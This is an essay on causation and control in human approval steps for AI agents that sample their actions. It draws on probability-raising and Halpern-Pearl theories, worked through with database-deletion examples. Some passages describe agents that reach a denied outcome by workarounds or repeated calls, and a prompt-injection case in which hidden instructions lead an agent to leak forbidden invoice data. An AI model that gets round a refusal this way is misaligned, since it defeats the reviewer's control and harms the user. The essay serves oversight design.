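# What a human approval causes when an AI agent might have acted anyway

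## Sampled agents and refusals that only lower the odds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and edits databases on a person's behalf. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask a person for permission. The person's answer often only partly decides what happens, although people usually assume that a yes allows the result and a no prevents it. The agent picks its actions partly at random, so the same request can end differently each time, and an agent that is refused may still reach the same result by other means. A refusal then makes the result less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the person says yes and the result follows, did the yes cause it, and how much control did the person have?

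The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) surveys the older, more general problem of how to think about causes that change the probability of their effects without determining whether those effects occur. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, although some smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do.

### How an agent picks its next action

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. A neural network takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats these steps until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. In an agent, some of the text is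 a command. The surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the text the network reads next.

Developers can make sampling less random. A setting called temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly when it is high and concentrates them on the most likely token as it approaches zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones up to a chosen total probability. Under any settings, the token probabilities determine how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. These action probabilities are the agent's policy, and a run is one course of events that the policy produces. An agent told to free disk space might have a 70% chance of emptying a cache, a 20% chance of asking to delete an old table, and a 10% chance of doing something else, but only one of these happens in any single run.

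A model's output can vary between identical requests even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to the servers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The server's load can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Someone sending a single request can't see or control that load, so to them the result is random.

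One changed token can alter the rest of an agent's run, because the agent reads its own earlier output before each new step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems, repeating each configuration ten times. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. Without chance, those three figures would be the same. On roughly 37% of the problems, then, five attempts by the same agent would include both a success and a failure. Success rates also varied between repeats at temperature zero. These were open models, smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the effects may be larger or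 smaller in those.

Chance matters more in some situations than in others. *ContractBench* (2026), which tested 25 models at temperature zero, reports that 86.6% of its pairings of a model with a task gave the same result on every repeat, and that the variation in the rest came mostly from a few tasks that depend on timing. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 scenarios, five times each, in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The share of scenarios with five identical answers ranged from 52.6% for the least consistent model to 93.6% for the most consistent. For some models, then, even whether the agent asks is partly luck. Because an agent can be nearly certain to do something in one situation and about as likely to do it as not in the next, a policy has to give probabilities for each situation.

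Much of the variation between an agent's runs is irrelevant to questions of cause. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that in business software, differences between executions matter only if they affect a property that the process depends on. Two runs that word their final reports differently but both leave a table in place count as the same for this purpose.

### What an approval step does

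Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe the usual safeguard, in which an agent stops and waits for a person's yes or no before taking an action that affects the outside world. Deciding which actions deserve a pause takes judgment. In an example from Pochampally, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply. Permanently deleting it is harder to justify under the same instruction.

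Approval works similarly across products. The model produces a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out a specific operation with specific inputs. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software then holds the call and pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes where it stopped. If the person approved the call, the tool executes.

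A denial blocks one tool call and gives the model new text to read. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes a rejection as text that the software returns to the model before the run continues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents much the same design, in which a denial blocks the tool and Claude receives a message with the reason and "may adjust its approach". The agent usually still has its task and its other tools, and it draws its next action from its policy in the new situation. This design is useful because an agent that abandoned the whole job at the first denial would be tiresome to use, and reviewers often deny a call because a better method exists. But the agent may instead find a worse method, or an equally unwelcome one.

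The person is asked about an action, but what usually matters is the outcome. An action they approve can still have an outcome they did not mean to approve. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request approves what looks like an ordinary email, and the auditor receives data the user had forbidden the agent to share.

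### Two ways a denial can fail

Sometimes a refused action goes ahead anyway. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed public automation workflows that contained an approval step. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the software carried out the action after the person chose Reject. Three of the four never checked the person's answer, and one of those three published a social media post whichever answer was given. An agent can also repeat a refused call, as agents in *LEANGUARD* (2026) often did, and the repeat succeeds if the block fails to stop it or a tired reviewer approves it.

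The other failure is a workaround, where the original call stays blocked but the agent reaches the same outcome by a different action. An agent that is not allowed to delete a particular table might write a clean-up script that removes every table nobody has read for a year, or rebuild the database from a file that leaves the table out. An agent that is still trying to free disk space will keep trying other ways to do it, even if it has no intention of defying the refusal.

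A leaking block is a software fault that engineers can find by testing and then repair. In one of the four faulty workflows, the rejection branch wrote the status "Approved", and changing that value fixed it. Workarounds are harder to prevent, because the reviewer would have to foresee every other way the agent could reach the outcome with its remaining tools. But for the person who said no, the table is gone in both cases. Deng and colleagues therefore define "refusal safety" by effects, requiring that the denied effect never occur after a denial, even if something later reverses it.

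### The two chances, a and d

Two numbers summarise how much the answer matters in a given situation. Let A stand for the person's answer, with A = 1 for approval and A = 0 for denial, and let E = 1 mean that the outcome occurs. Then

a = P(E = 1 | do(A = 1))

d = P(E = 1 | do(A = 0)).

The chance of the outcome is a if the person approves and d if the person denies. The value of d includes every way the outcome can still happen after a denial, whether through a failed block or a workaround.

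The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this differs from observing the value, because an observed value also gives information about what produced it.

For approvals the difference is a practical one. Suppose that half of an agent's deletion requests come from urgent jobs and half from routine ones, and that after a denial the agent finds a workaround 60% of the time in urgent jobs and 20% of the time in routine ones. Suppose too that reviewers, who are warier of urgent jobs, deny three quarters of the urgent requests and one quarter of the routine ones. Three quarters of all denials then fall on urgent jobs, and someone who reads the logs will find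 that the outcome followed a denial in

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

of cases. But if a coin toss or an experimenter had set the answers, denials would have fallen equally on both kinds of job, and the figure would have been

0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.40.

For this mix of requests, d is 0.40. The logged figure of 0.50 combines the effect of a denial with which requests the reviewers tended to deny, so using it as d would understate how much refusals achieve.

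### Tendencies and actual causes

Knowing a and d is not enough to determine what caused a particular deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causation, as in "Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer". The general claim describes a tendency and can be true of people who never fall ill. The claim about Jill describes what happened in her case, and it implies that she smoked and developed the disease.

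An action can make an outcome more likely without causing it. In a stock example, Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's misses. Throws like Billy's tend to shatter bottles, and his made this bottle's shattering more likely, but it did not shatter the bottle. The numbers a and d describe tendencies, meaning what approvals and denials make likely in a situation. They are the same whether this particular run ends with the table deleted or intact. "The approval caused the deletion" is a claim about what happened in one run.

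### When nothing is left to chance

All-or-nothing values hide much of the difficulty. When a = 1 and d = 0, the outcome is certain after a yes and impossible after a no. Deng and colleagues have this ideal in mind when they count approval as effective control only if rejected work stops and approved work gets done. If the person says yes and the table disappears, the approval caused the deletion and the person controlled it, with no causation or control left to divide.

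Now take a = d = 1, so that the table is deleted whatever the person answers. The approver could not have saved it, but it may not follow that the approval caused nothing. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and cannot miss, while Billy stands ready and would certainly have thrown and hit it if she had not. The bottle would have broken either way, yet the usual verdict is that Suzy's throw broke it and Billy did nothing. Philosophers call this preemption, where one potential cause brings about the outcome and thereby keeps a backup from doing so. The agent's case has the same structure, because the approved command deletes the table and the workaround that would have followed a denial never starts. Whether the approval also counts as a cause, as Suzy's throw does, is open to dispute.

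Still, when the outcome is certain after either an approval or a denial, each question seems to have a yes or no answer, even if people disagree about which. Either a denial would have saved the table or it would not. This is no longer so for values between zero and one. When d is 0.30, a denial would probably have saved the table, but it is unclear how "probably" affects a claim about causation, or whether control can come in degrees.

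### An old table, an approval and a deletion

Suppose an agent tidying a company's database asks to delete an old table. If the person approves, the chance that the table is deleted is a = 0.90, because the command may fail or the agent may notice that another program still uses the table and change course. If the person denies the request, the chance is d = 0.30. The block works and nobody else is about to delete the table, so the whole 0.30 comes from the agent's workarounds. Over a thousand such requests, approving every one would lead to about 900 deletions and denying every one to about 300.

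The person approves, and the agent runs the approved command, which deletes the table. Did the approval cause the deletion, and what share of control over it did the approver have?

The run's log alone is not enough to answer either question. It records the request, the approval, the command and the missing table, but not what would have followed a denial. Restarting the agent from the same point and denying the request would help to estimate d, but it would produce a new run with new random draws. It would not show what would have happened in this run after a denial because, as Chatzi and colleagues point out, an ordinary sampler does not specify what it would have drawn if the probabilities had been different and everything else the same.

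Four views give different answers to the two questions. On the first, causes raise the chances of their effects, so the approval caused the deletion because it raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, and the size of that increase is the natural basis for assigning it a share. On the second, causes work through the route actually taken, so the approval caused the deletion because it released the command that removed the table, and a workaround that never began does not count against it. On the third, each run has its own fact about what a refusal would have done. A refusal would have saved the table in some approved runs and not in others, and the probabilities express how likely it is that this run was one in which the table would have been saved. On the fourth, control is the power to prevent, so what matters is how far a refusal could have saved the table, and whether the approver was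 really what Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a gate, without whose contribution nothing gets through.

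## The view that an approval causes whatever it makes more likely

On the chance-raising view, the approval caused the deletion of the old table because it raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.90.

On this view, an approval can cause an outcome without making it certain. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis points out that many people believe most events had some chance of not happening, yet still make ordinary causal claims. A theory on which all those claims are false is hard to believe. Lewis imagines someone who wires a bomb to a randomiser. Setting the randomiser low makes it less likely that this person will cause an explosion, but if the bomb goes off, the person caused it. Likewise, if approving an action carries a 2% risk of wiping a disk and denying it carries none, the approval causes the damage whenever the disk is wiped.

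The view is also easy to test. An engineer can save the agent's state at the moment of the request, restart it many times, choose each answer at random and count the deletions. With 100 restarts under each answer, the measured difference in deletion rates would rarely be more than about 0.11 from its true value of 0.60. The test doesn't require working out what would have happened in any particular run under the other answer. Strict dependence is the limiting case where a = 1 and d = 0. The answer then determines whether the agent deletes, so a deterministic agent needs no separate theory.

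### From Suppes to Lewis

The philosopher Patrick Suppes worked out a version of the view in a 1970 monograph and restated its definitions in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984). An event B is a prima facie cause of an event A if B comes earlier and

P(A | B) > P(A).

One of Suppes's illustrations uses old data on cholera. Of 818 people, 749 (about 92%) escaped the disease. Of the 279 who were inoculated, 276 (about 99%) escaped it. Inoculation was therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

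Some prima facie causes are spurious. Suppose reviewers mostly approve requests to delete tables that will expire that night anyway. Deletion will then be more common among tables with an approval. But if deletion is equally common with or without an approval, both among the tables due to expire and among the rest, the approvals did not cause the deletions. Suppes calls a prima facie cause spurious if some earlier way of dividing up the possibilities makes it irrelevant to the effect, and genuine otherwise.

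This view works badly for a reviewer who approves everything. A conditional probability is a quotient and, as Lewis observes, is undefined when the condition has probability zero. If the reviewer never denies a request, the probability of deletion given a denial is undefined, and the probability of deletion given an approval equals the overall probability of deletion. Suppes's inequality therefore fails, and the view implies that the most careless reviewer's approvals cause nothing.

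Lewis avoids this by comparing the actual chance of the effect with the chance it would have had. (The quantities a and d, being set by intervention, have the same advantage.) On Lewis's account, an event e causally depends on a separate event c if four things hold:

1. c and e both occur.
2. Immediately after c, the chance of e is x.
3. If c had not occurred, the chance of e at that same time would have been some value y. There need not be one definite y, so long as every value it might have had meets the next condition.
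4. y is much less than x.

"Much less" means less by a large factor, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts just as a fall from 100% to 10% does.

The example of the old table may not satisfy the fourth clause, because the factor there is only three. Lewis sets no threshold, but his illustrations are all tenfold, and no approval could raise the chance that much here. If a denied agent finds a workaround 30% of the time, even an approval that guaranteed the deletion would multiply its chance by only 3.3. An approval that raised the chance from 0.001 to 0.01 would easily satisfy the clause. It seems odd that the old-table approval should be the doubtful case, since it has by far the larger effect on the number of deleted tables.

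Lewis can still count the approval as a cause in some cases, because he treats dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. On his account, c causes e whenever a chain of dependences leads from c to e. The database starting to execute the approved command could be a link in such a chain. If the human had denied the command, the block would have given that event no chance of happening, so the event depends on the approval however large a factor the probability must rise by. The deletion in turn depends on the database starting to execute the command if, without that, the table would by then have been very likely to survive. In that case, the approval is a cause of the deletion.

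### A version that a program can check

Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, turn chance-raising into a property that software can verify. A Markov decision process is a set of states with some available actions in each, where every action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A scheduler chooses the actions. It may choose at random and may take the whole history into account, so an agent's policy is a scheduler. Causes and effects are sets of states, such as "the person has approved" and "the table is gone". For the first set to be a cause of the second, every scheduler that can reach the cause must satisfy

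Pr(effect | cause) > Pr(effect).

For a single policy this reduces to something familiar. Let q be the chance that the person approves, and suppose the answer depends on nothing else that affects the outcome. The overall chance of deletion is qa + (1 − q)d, so approval raises it by

a − [qa + (1 − q)d] = (1 − q)(a − d).

For any q strictly between zero and one, the difference is positive exactly when a is greater than d. If q = 0.5 in the example of the old table, the comparison is between 0.90 and 0.60. If q = 1, the difference is zero, and the problem of the careless reviewer returns. A modeller therefore has to model the person's answer as a chance event in the process. If the scheduler could choose the answer, a scheduler that always asked and always approved would make the two probabilities equal, and approval would never count as a cause.

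The condition is very demanding because it must hold for "every scheduler", including policies the agent doesn't have. One such policy abandons the job after an approval and uses a workaround that never fails after a denial. If the agent's tools permit that policy, approval isn't a cause of deletion in that system, however the actual agent behaves. This would suit an engineer who wants a guarantee that still holds after retraining. For a question about one agent on one occasion, it makes more sense to fix the policy, which turns the process into a Markov chain, where outcomes vary only by chance.

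The definition comes in two variants. A strict cause must raise the chance at every one of its states, while a global cause need only do so taken as a whole. An example from Baier and colleagues shows the difference once approvals fill it in. With probability 1/3 the person approves a delete command, and the table certainly goes. With probability 1/3 the person approves an archive command, and the table goes a quarter of the time. In the remaining third of runs nobody approves anything, and the table goes in a quarter of those too. The overall chance of deletion is

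1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2.

Given that one of the two approvals occurs, the chance of the effect is (5/12) / (2/3) = 5/8, so the two approvals together are a global cause. They are not a strict cause, because the chance after approval of the archive command is only 1/4. Every strict cause is also a global cause, since the chance for the whole set is a weighted average of the chances for its members. The strict variant suits someone looking for particular states to avoid. The global variant is better when something else fixes the set, such as when asking which of several agents' decisions caused the effect, or when a monitor cannot distinguish the states.

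Testing a few simple policies isn't enough to establish either variant. In another of the examples, one option always reaches the effect without passing through the cause. The other reaches the cause half the time, and from there the effect half the time. A policy that always takes the second option satisfies the inequality, since the effect has probability 1/2 after the cause and 1/4 overall. A policy that always takes the first never reaches the cause, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. But a policy that tosses a coin between them gives the effect a probability of 5/8 overall and only 1/2 after the cause, which refutes the claim. In a further example, the refutation needs a policy that remembers having visited a state before. Language-model agents sample their actions and reread their own transcripts, so randomized policies and policies with memory are both realistic for them.

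*Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) shows that a program can still check a proposed strict cause in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the model. Checking a global cause is in the class coNP, where a false claim always has a short refutation that a program can verify quickly. For Markov chains, this check also takes polynomial time. Finding the global cause that precedes the largest share of the effects is harder, and is NP-hard in general. The paper also mentions a logic whose formulas can compare a scheduler that takes a given action with one that doesn't. This is closer to comparing a with d than the inequality above is, because the inequality compares the chance after the cause with the average under the same scheduler.

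### A second case: the approval makes deletion less likely

Suppose the agent asks to run a clumsy clean-up script that succeeds in deleting the table half the time. If the person says no, the agent tries a direct database command with probability 0.9, and that command succeeds with probability 0.9. If the person says yes, the agent runs the script and leaves it at that, whether or not the script works. Then

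a = 0.50

d = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The script runs only because the person approves, and it deletes the table. But the approval lowered the chance of deletion by 0.31, so on the simple view it did not cause the deletion. This is a case of probabilistic preemption, because the approval started a process that was less likely to delete the table than the one it prevented.

Salmon (1980), in *Probabilistic Causality*, shows that this pattern is ordinary. In the dice game craps, a player has slightly less than an even chance of winning. A first throw of four cuts that chance to one in three, but the player can still win by throwing another four before a seven, and the first four is then a step towards the win. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, discusses a medical example. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes thrombosis more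 often. If a woman takes the pills, doesn't become pregnant and develops thrombosis, the pills may have caused it even though they lowered her overall risk.

Defenders of chance-raising can answer some of these cases by taking more of the history into account. In a much-discussed example, a golfer slices a shot, and the ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting a tree usually lowers the chance that a ball goes in, but this ball was already flying wide, so the tree raised it. This reply doesn't help with the clean-up script, because both a and d already start from the moment of the answer, with everything before it held fixed.

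Lewis's account does better because it traces causation through a chain of events. Each event raises the chance of the next, even if the first lowers the chance of the last. In his example, someone throws a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch caused the effect, although it made the effect less likely. The chain runs through some event in the unreliable system after the reliable one has shut down. That event would have been improbable if nobody had thrown the switch, and by then the effect would have been improbable without that event. For the script, the event might be its first instruction to the database. A denial would have ruled out that instruction, and once the agent had committed itself to the script alone, the table would probably have survived without the instruction.

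The rescue depends on the backup being out of action. Now suppose the agent would also turn to the direct command whenever the script failed. The chance under approval becomes

a = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.81 = 0.905,

so approval raises the chance again, from 0.81, and simple chance-raising counts it as a cause. Lewis's version does not. The approval multiplies the chance by only about 1.1, and the chain no longer helps, because at every moment before the table goes the agent stands ready to delete it another way. Without the script's instruction the chance would still have been 0.81. For an agent that keeps trying until the job is done, which is how developers usually want agents to behave, this is the more realistic version of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis himself acknowledged trouble with some kinds of preemption.

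Chains also count too many things as causes. Glynn objects that they make causation transitive by definition, so whatever causes a cause of something also causes that thing. Suppose the approved deletion sets off an alert, an administrator sees it and restores the table from a backup, and the table is there the next morning. Each event depends on the one before it, so the approval counts as a cause of the table's being there the next morning, even though it only put the table in danger.

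### A third case: the approved command fails

In the opposite kind of counterexample the approval raises the chance and does none of the work. Another team's nightly job has a 0.50 chance of deleting the table, whatever the agent does. The agent asks to run a command with a 0.90 chance of deleting it. The table survives an approval only if both fail, so

d = 0.50

a = 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95.

The person approves, the command fails because a file is locked, and the nightly job deletes the table. The approval nearly doubled the chance that the table would be deleted, but it didn't cause the deletion, just as Billy's stray rock didn't break the bottle. Philosophers call this fizzling. It would happen in 5% of approved runs, and in about one in nineteen of the approved runs that end with the table deleted.

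Lewis requires a large factor, which excludes this approval only because of the probabilities in this example, where 0.95 is less than twice 0.50. If the nightly job had only a 0.05 chance of deleting the table, approval would raise the chance of deletion to 0.905, a factor of 18, and the command could still fail on the night the job succeeded.

A defender of this view can deny that anything has gone wrong. Hitchcock (2004), in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, attributes to Lewis and to the philosopher Paul Humphreys a picture in which causes contribute to a "probability pool". Each cause adds to the chance of the effect, and if the effect happens, there is no further fact about which contribution produced it. Some cases do look like this. Suppose a rope has a 50% chance of breaking when one person pulls it and 75% when two do. If it breaks with two people pulling,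 it would be silly to insist that only one of them broke it. Now suppose two gunmen, each with a 50% chance of hitting, fire at a vase. The chances are the same as for the rope, but if the first bullet hits and the second misses, the second gunman did not break the vase. The first bullet hitting the vase was a further causal event, which happened after the shots had fixed the chances.

Both kinds of case arise with agents. The nightly job and the approved command are like the two bullets, since we can tell from the database log which of them removed the table. The pool is a better model of what happens before the agent draws an action. If an earlier approval and a line in the agent's instructions each make a delete command more likely, and the agent then chooses one, it has made a single draw from a single set of probabilities, so it is hard to see what could make it true that the approval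 produced the choice and the instruction didn't.

Hitchcock considers several ways of defending the chance-raising view against the gunmen example, and they also apply to approvals. One is to describe the outcome more precisely. The approval raised the chance of deletion, but not the chance of deletion by the nightly job. This gives the right answer only if the approval made no difference to the job's chances, and people reach their verdict on the vase without checking for any such effect. Another is to compare chances just before the effect instead of just after the cause. By the time the job ran, the command had failed, and the approval no longer made deletion more likely. This works if the command would not have been tried again. If the agent was still retrying when the job ran, the approval was raising the chance of deletion until the last moment and would still count as a cause.

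### Retreating to the policy

Hitchcock observes that cases like the gunmen threaten only claims about actual causes, not claims about tendencies. A defender of chance-raising could therefore drop the question of what caused the deletion in a single run and say only that approvals tend to produce deletions with this agent in this situation.

Such claims are true in the awkward cases and useful to whoever sets the rules. Approving a thousand requests to run the clumsy script would lead to about 500 deletions, and denying them all would lead to about 810. A reviewer whose only aim was to keep the tables should therefore approve them, but inspecting successful scripts would not reveal this.

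The tendency depends on the mix of situations. Suppose 90% of an agent's requests are like the one about the old table and 10% are like the one about the script. Approval then raises the average chance of deletion from 0.351 to 0.86, even though it lowers the chance in the 10% of situations like the script. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over such mixtures. Nancy Cartwright required a cause to raise the chance in every background situation, while John Dupré required only that it do so on average over a representative sample, which is what a randomised trial measures. Approval therefore causes deletion for this agent under Dupré's rule but not under Cartwright's. Anyone who reports the two averages should also report that approval lowers the chance of deletion in a tenth of situations, or reviewers will deny scripts they ought to approve.

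But the retreat leaves unanswered the owner's question of whether this particular approval deleted the missing table. Hitchcock is reluctant to treat tendencies and actual causes as unrelated, and Suppes offers a way to connect them. Suppes argues that inferences from general statistics to individual cases are uncertain but not faulty for that reason. The fullest knowledge of an individual case, though, rests on the detailed path it actually followed. In the case with the nightly job, someone who knows only that the person approved and that the table is gone should put the probability that the approved command had already failed at about 5%. Reading the log settles whether it had failed, and therefore whether the approval deleted the table, while a and d are still 0.95 and 0.50. Later versions of chance-raising try to use this information by holding the other routes fixed at what actually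 happened on them, which makes the verdict depend on the route the approval opened.

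## The view that an approval causes what happens through the approved route

On this view, the approval caused the deletion of the old table because it released the command that did this. The workarounds a denial might have led to don't matter, because none of them began.

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for someone's act. That test fails in cases of preemption, such as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl revised the test to hold certain other facts fixed. As Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw was a cause.

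The definition is relative to a causal model, a list of variables with equations that calculate the values of some variables from the values of others. Holding a fact fixed means replacing the equation for its variable with the chosen value, which is the intervention that "do" denotes. The equations are deterministic, so the definition has to be adapted before it applies to an agent that samples its actions.

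### Fenton-Glynn's definition

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, puts probabilities in place of the equations and a comparison of chances in place of the but-for test. For an approval and an outcome, the definition works as follows:

1. The person approved and the outcome occurred.
2. Sort the model's other variables into two groups. The group Z describes the route by which the approval may have led to the outcome. The group B is the background, including any backup.
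3. Choose a value for each background variable and hold it there by intervention. Call these values b.
4. With the background held at b, the outcome must be more likely after an approval than after a denial.
5. Now add to the approval side any part of what actually happened along the route. Whichever part we add, the outcome must still be more likely than after a denial.

The approval is an actual cause if at least one way of carrying out steps 2 and 3 passes the rest. In symbols, let Z′ be any selection of the route variables, including none of them, and let z* be their actual values. Then for every Z′,

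P(E = 1 | do(A = 1, B = b, Z′ = z*)) > P(E = 1 | do(A = 0, B = b)).

A further clause strips idle parts out of compound causes, but a single yes or no has no parts to strip.

Step 4 keeps the backup from masking the approval's effect. Step 5 checks that the route was complete. An approval that starts a promising process can pass step 4 even if the process later stops, but it fails step 5 once we add the point at which the process stopped.

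Fenton-Glynn's own example has two mafia bosses. Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief, and Barzini orders Turk to do the same, though Turk will get a chance only if Sonny doesn't shoot. Sonny shoots with probability 0.9 and then kills with probability 0.5. Turk, given the chance, shoots with probability 0.9 and then kills with probability 0.9. Sonny shoots and the chief dies. Corleone's order lowered the chance of this death from 0.81 to

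0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.531,

yet it caused the death. Barzini's order raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531 and caused nothing.

Under the definition, Corleone's order caused the death and Barzini's did not. If we hold fixed that Turk didn't shoot, Corleone's order raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.45, or to 0.50 once we add that Sonny shot. If we suppose instead that Sonny didn't shoot, Barzini's order raises the chance from about 0 to 0.81, but the chance falls back to about 0 once we add that Turk didn't in fact shoot. No other choice of background facts makes Barzini's order a cause of the death.

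Some agents' instructions contain a counterpart to Barzini's order, a line telling the agent to find another way if a person refuses. That line makes deletions more likely, but when the person approves and the approved command carries out the deletion, the line is not a cause of it.

### The clean-up script and the failed command

Approving the clumsy clean-up script lowered the chance of deletion from 0.81 to 0.50. In the actual run the agent never tried the direct command that a denial would probably have led to, so we can put that in the background and hold it fixed:

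P(deleted | do(approve, no direct command)) = 0.50

P(deleted | do(deny, no direct command)) = 0.

The upper figure stays at 0.50 when we add that the script ran, and rises to 1 when we add that its instruction to the database succeeded. It is above 0 in every case, so the approval caused the deletion.

The result is the same if the agent would also have turned to the direct command whenever the script failed, which is the case where Lewis's chain of dependences fails. The script succeeded, so the direct command still didn't run, and holding that fixed gives 0.50 against 0 again. This view therefore handles persistent agents better than Lewis's account does.

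In the other awkward case, the approved command had a 0.90 chance of working but failed on a locked file, and another team's nightly job, which had a 0.50 chance of deleting the table, did so. The route now includes whether the approved command worked. With no background variable held fixed,

P(deleted | do(approve)) = 0.95

P(deleted | do(approve, command fails)) = 0.50

P(deleted | do(deny)) = 0.50.

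The approval passes step 4, since 0.95 is more than 0.50, but fails step 5, since 0.50 is not more than 0.50. It still fails if we suppose that the nightly job left the table alone, because adding the command's failure changes 0.90 against 0 to 0 against 0. It also fails if we suppose that the job was certain to delete the table, which gives 1 against 1. The approval was therefore not a cause, and the log entry recording the locked file is the deciding evidence.

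### Working around a denial and ignoring it

The verdict on the script didn't depend on the 0.81, and the verdict on the old table doesn't depend on d. If the whole 0.90 comes from the approved command, then with the workarounds held off, the probability of deletion is 0.90 after an approval and 0 after a refusal, whether d is 0.30 or 0.99. Even when the deletion is certain after either answer, holding off the workarounds gives probabilities of 1 and 0. The approval then causes the deletion, as Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, although a refusal would not have prevented it.

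The result is different for software that never reads the answer, such as the workflow that published a social media post after either a yes or a no. Here too a = d, but there is only one route, from the request to the command to the post. If we hold fixed that the command ran, the post appears after either answer. If we hold fixed that it didn't run, the post appears after neither. If we leave the command free, the post is equally likely after a yes or a no. The approval therefore isn't a cause of the post, because there is no idle backup route that we could hold fixed to make the answer matter.

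Two agents with exactly the same a and d can therefore get different verdicts. The approval is a cause if the agent would otherwise have reached the outcome by a distinct workaround, but not if it would have taken the identical action regardless. This makes sense, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect, while one that opens a working gate causes whatever the agent does through it. The verdicts are harder to accept for the table's owner, who would have lost the table either way and may not see why the approver's part in the loss should depend on which command the agent would otherwise have used.

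It can also be hard to say whether two actions are the same. Some agents respond to a refusal by sending the same call again. Suppose the block would have failed on the second attempt. In a model with one variable for "the delete command takes effect", the person's answer makes no difference, so the approval isn't a cause. In a model with separate variables for the first and second attempts, we can hold the second at its actual value, "never made", and the approval is a cause. The model with two variables seems better, because an engineer could block either attempt without blocking the other.

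Halpern discusses a railway example with the same structure, in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip did not cause the arrival. If each track has its own variable, we can hold fixed that the train didn't go left, and the flip did cause the arrival. Halpern's remedy is to take normality into account. One refinement of the definition excludes situations less normal than what happened, such as a train staying off the left-hand track when the switch points left.

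For agents, this remedy would make the verdict depend on d again. To count the approval as a cause, we have to imagine that the person refuses and the agent uses no workaround. That is the usual result of a refusal when d is 0.30, but it is very rare when d is 0.99. At 0.99, anyone who measures normality by frequency would have to disregard it, so the approval would no longer count as a cause. Fenton-Glynn leaves the refinement out, citing doubts about whether the original definition needs it. Frequency also seems the wrong standard for an approval step, since the purpose of the step is to make refused agents stop.

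### Adding a variable for "acted on the approval"

Someone who thinks the approver of that social media post should count as a cause might try a richer model that replaces the variable "the command ran" with two variables, "the agent acted on the approval" and "the agent acted despite a denial". In the actual run, the second variable was "no". If we hold it at "no" and suppose that the person refused, no command runs and no post appears. The approval therefore counts as a cause in the richer model, although only the description of the case has changed.

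Halpern doesn't much object to moves like this. In one example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Under Halpern's modified definition, the lightning is only part of a cause. Adding variables for "lightning alone", "match alone" and "both" makes the lightning a cause in its own right. Halpern calls this a feature, arguing that someone who includes such variables must care how the fire came about.

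Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation* sets conditions on acceptable models that would block the move. The values of different variables must not be logically related, so that we don't mistake a matter of definition for a causal connection. "The agent acted on the approval" breaks this condition because it can't be true unless the person approved. The values must also describe reasonably natural and intrinsic states of affairs. When software does exactly the same thing after a yes and after a no, the two runs of the command do not differ intrinsically.

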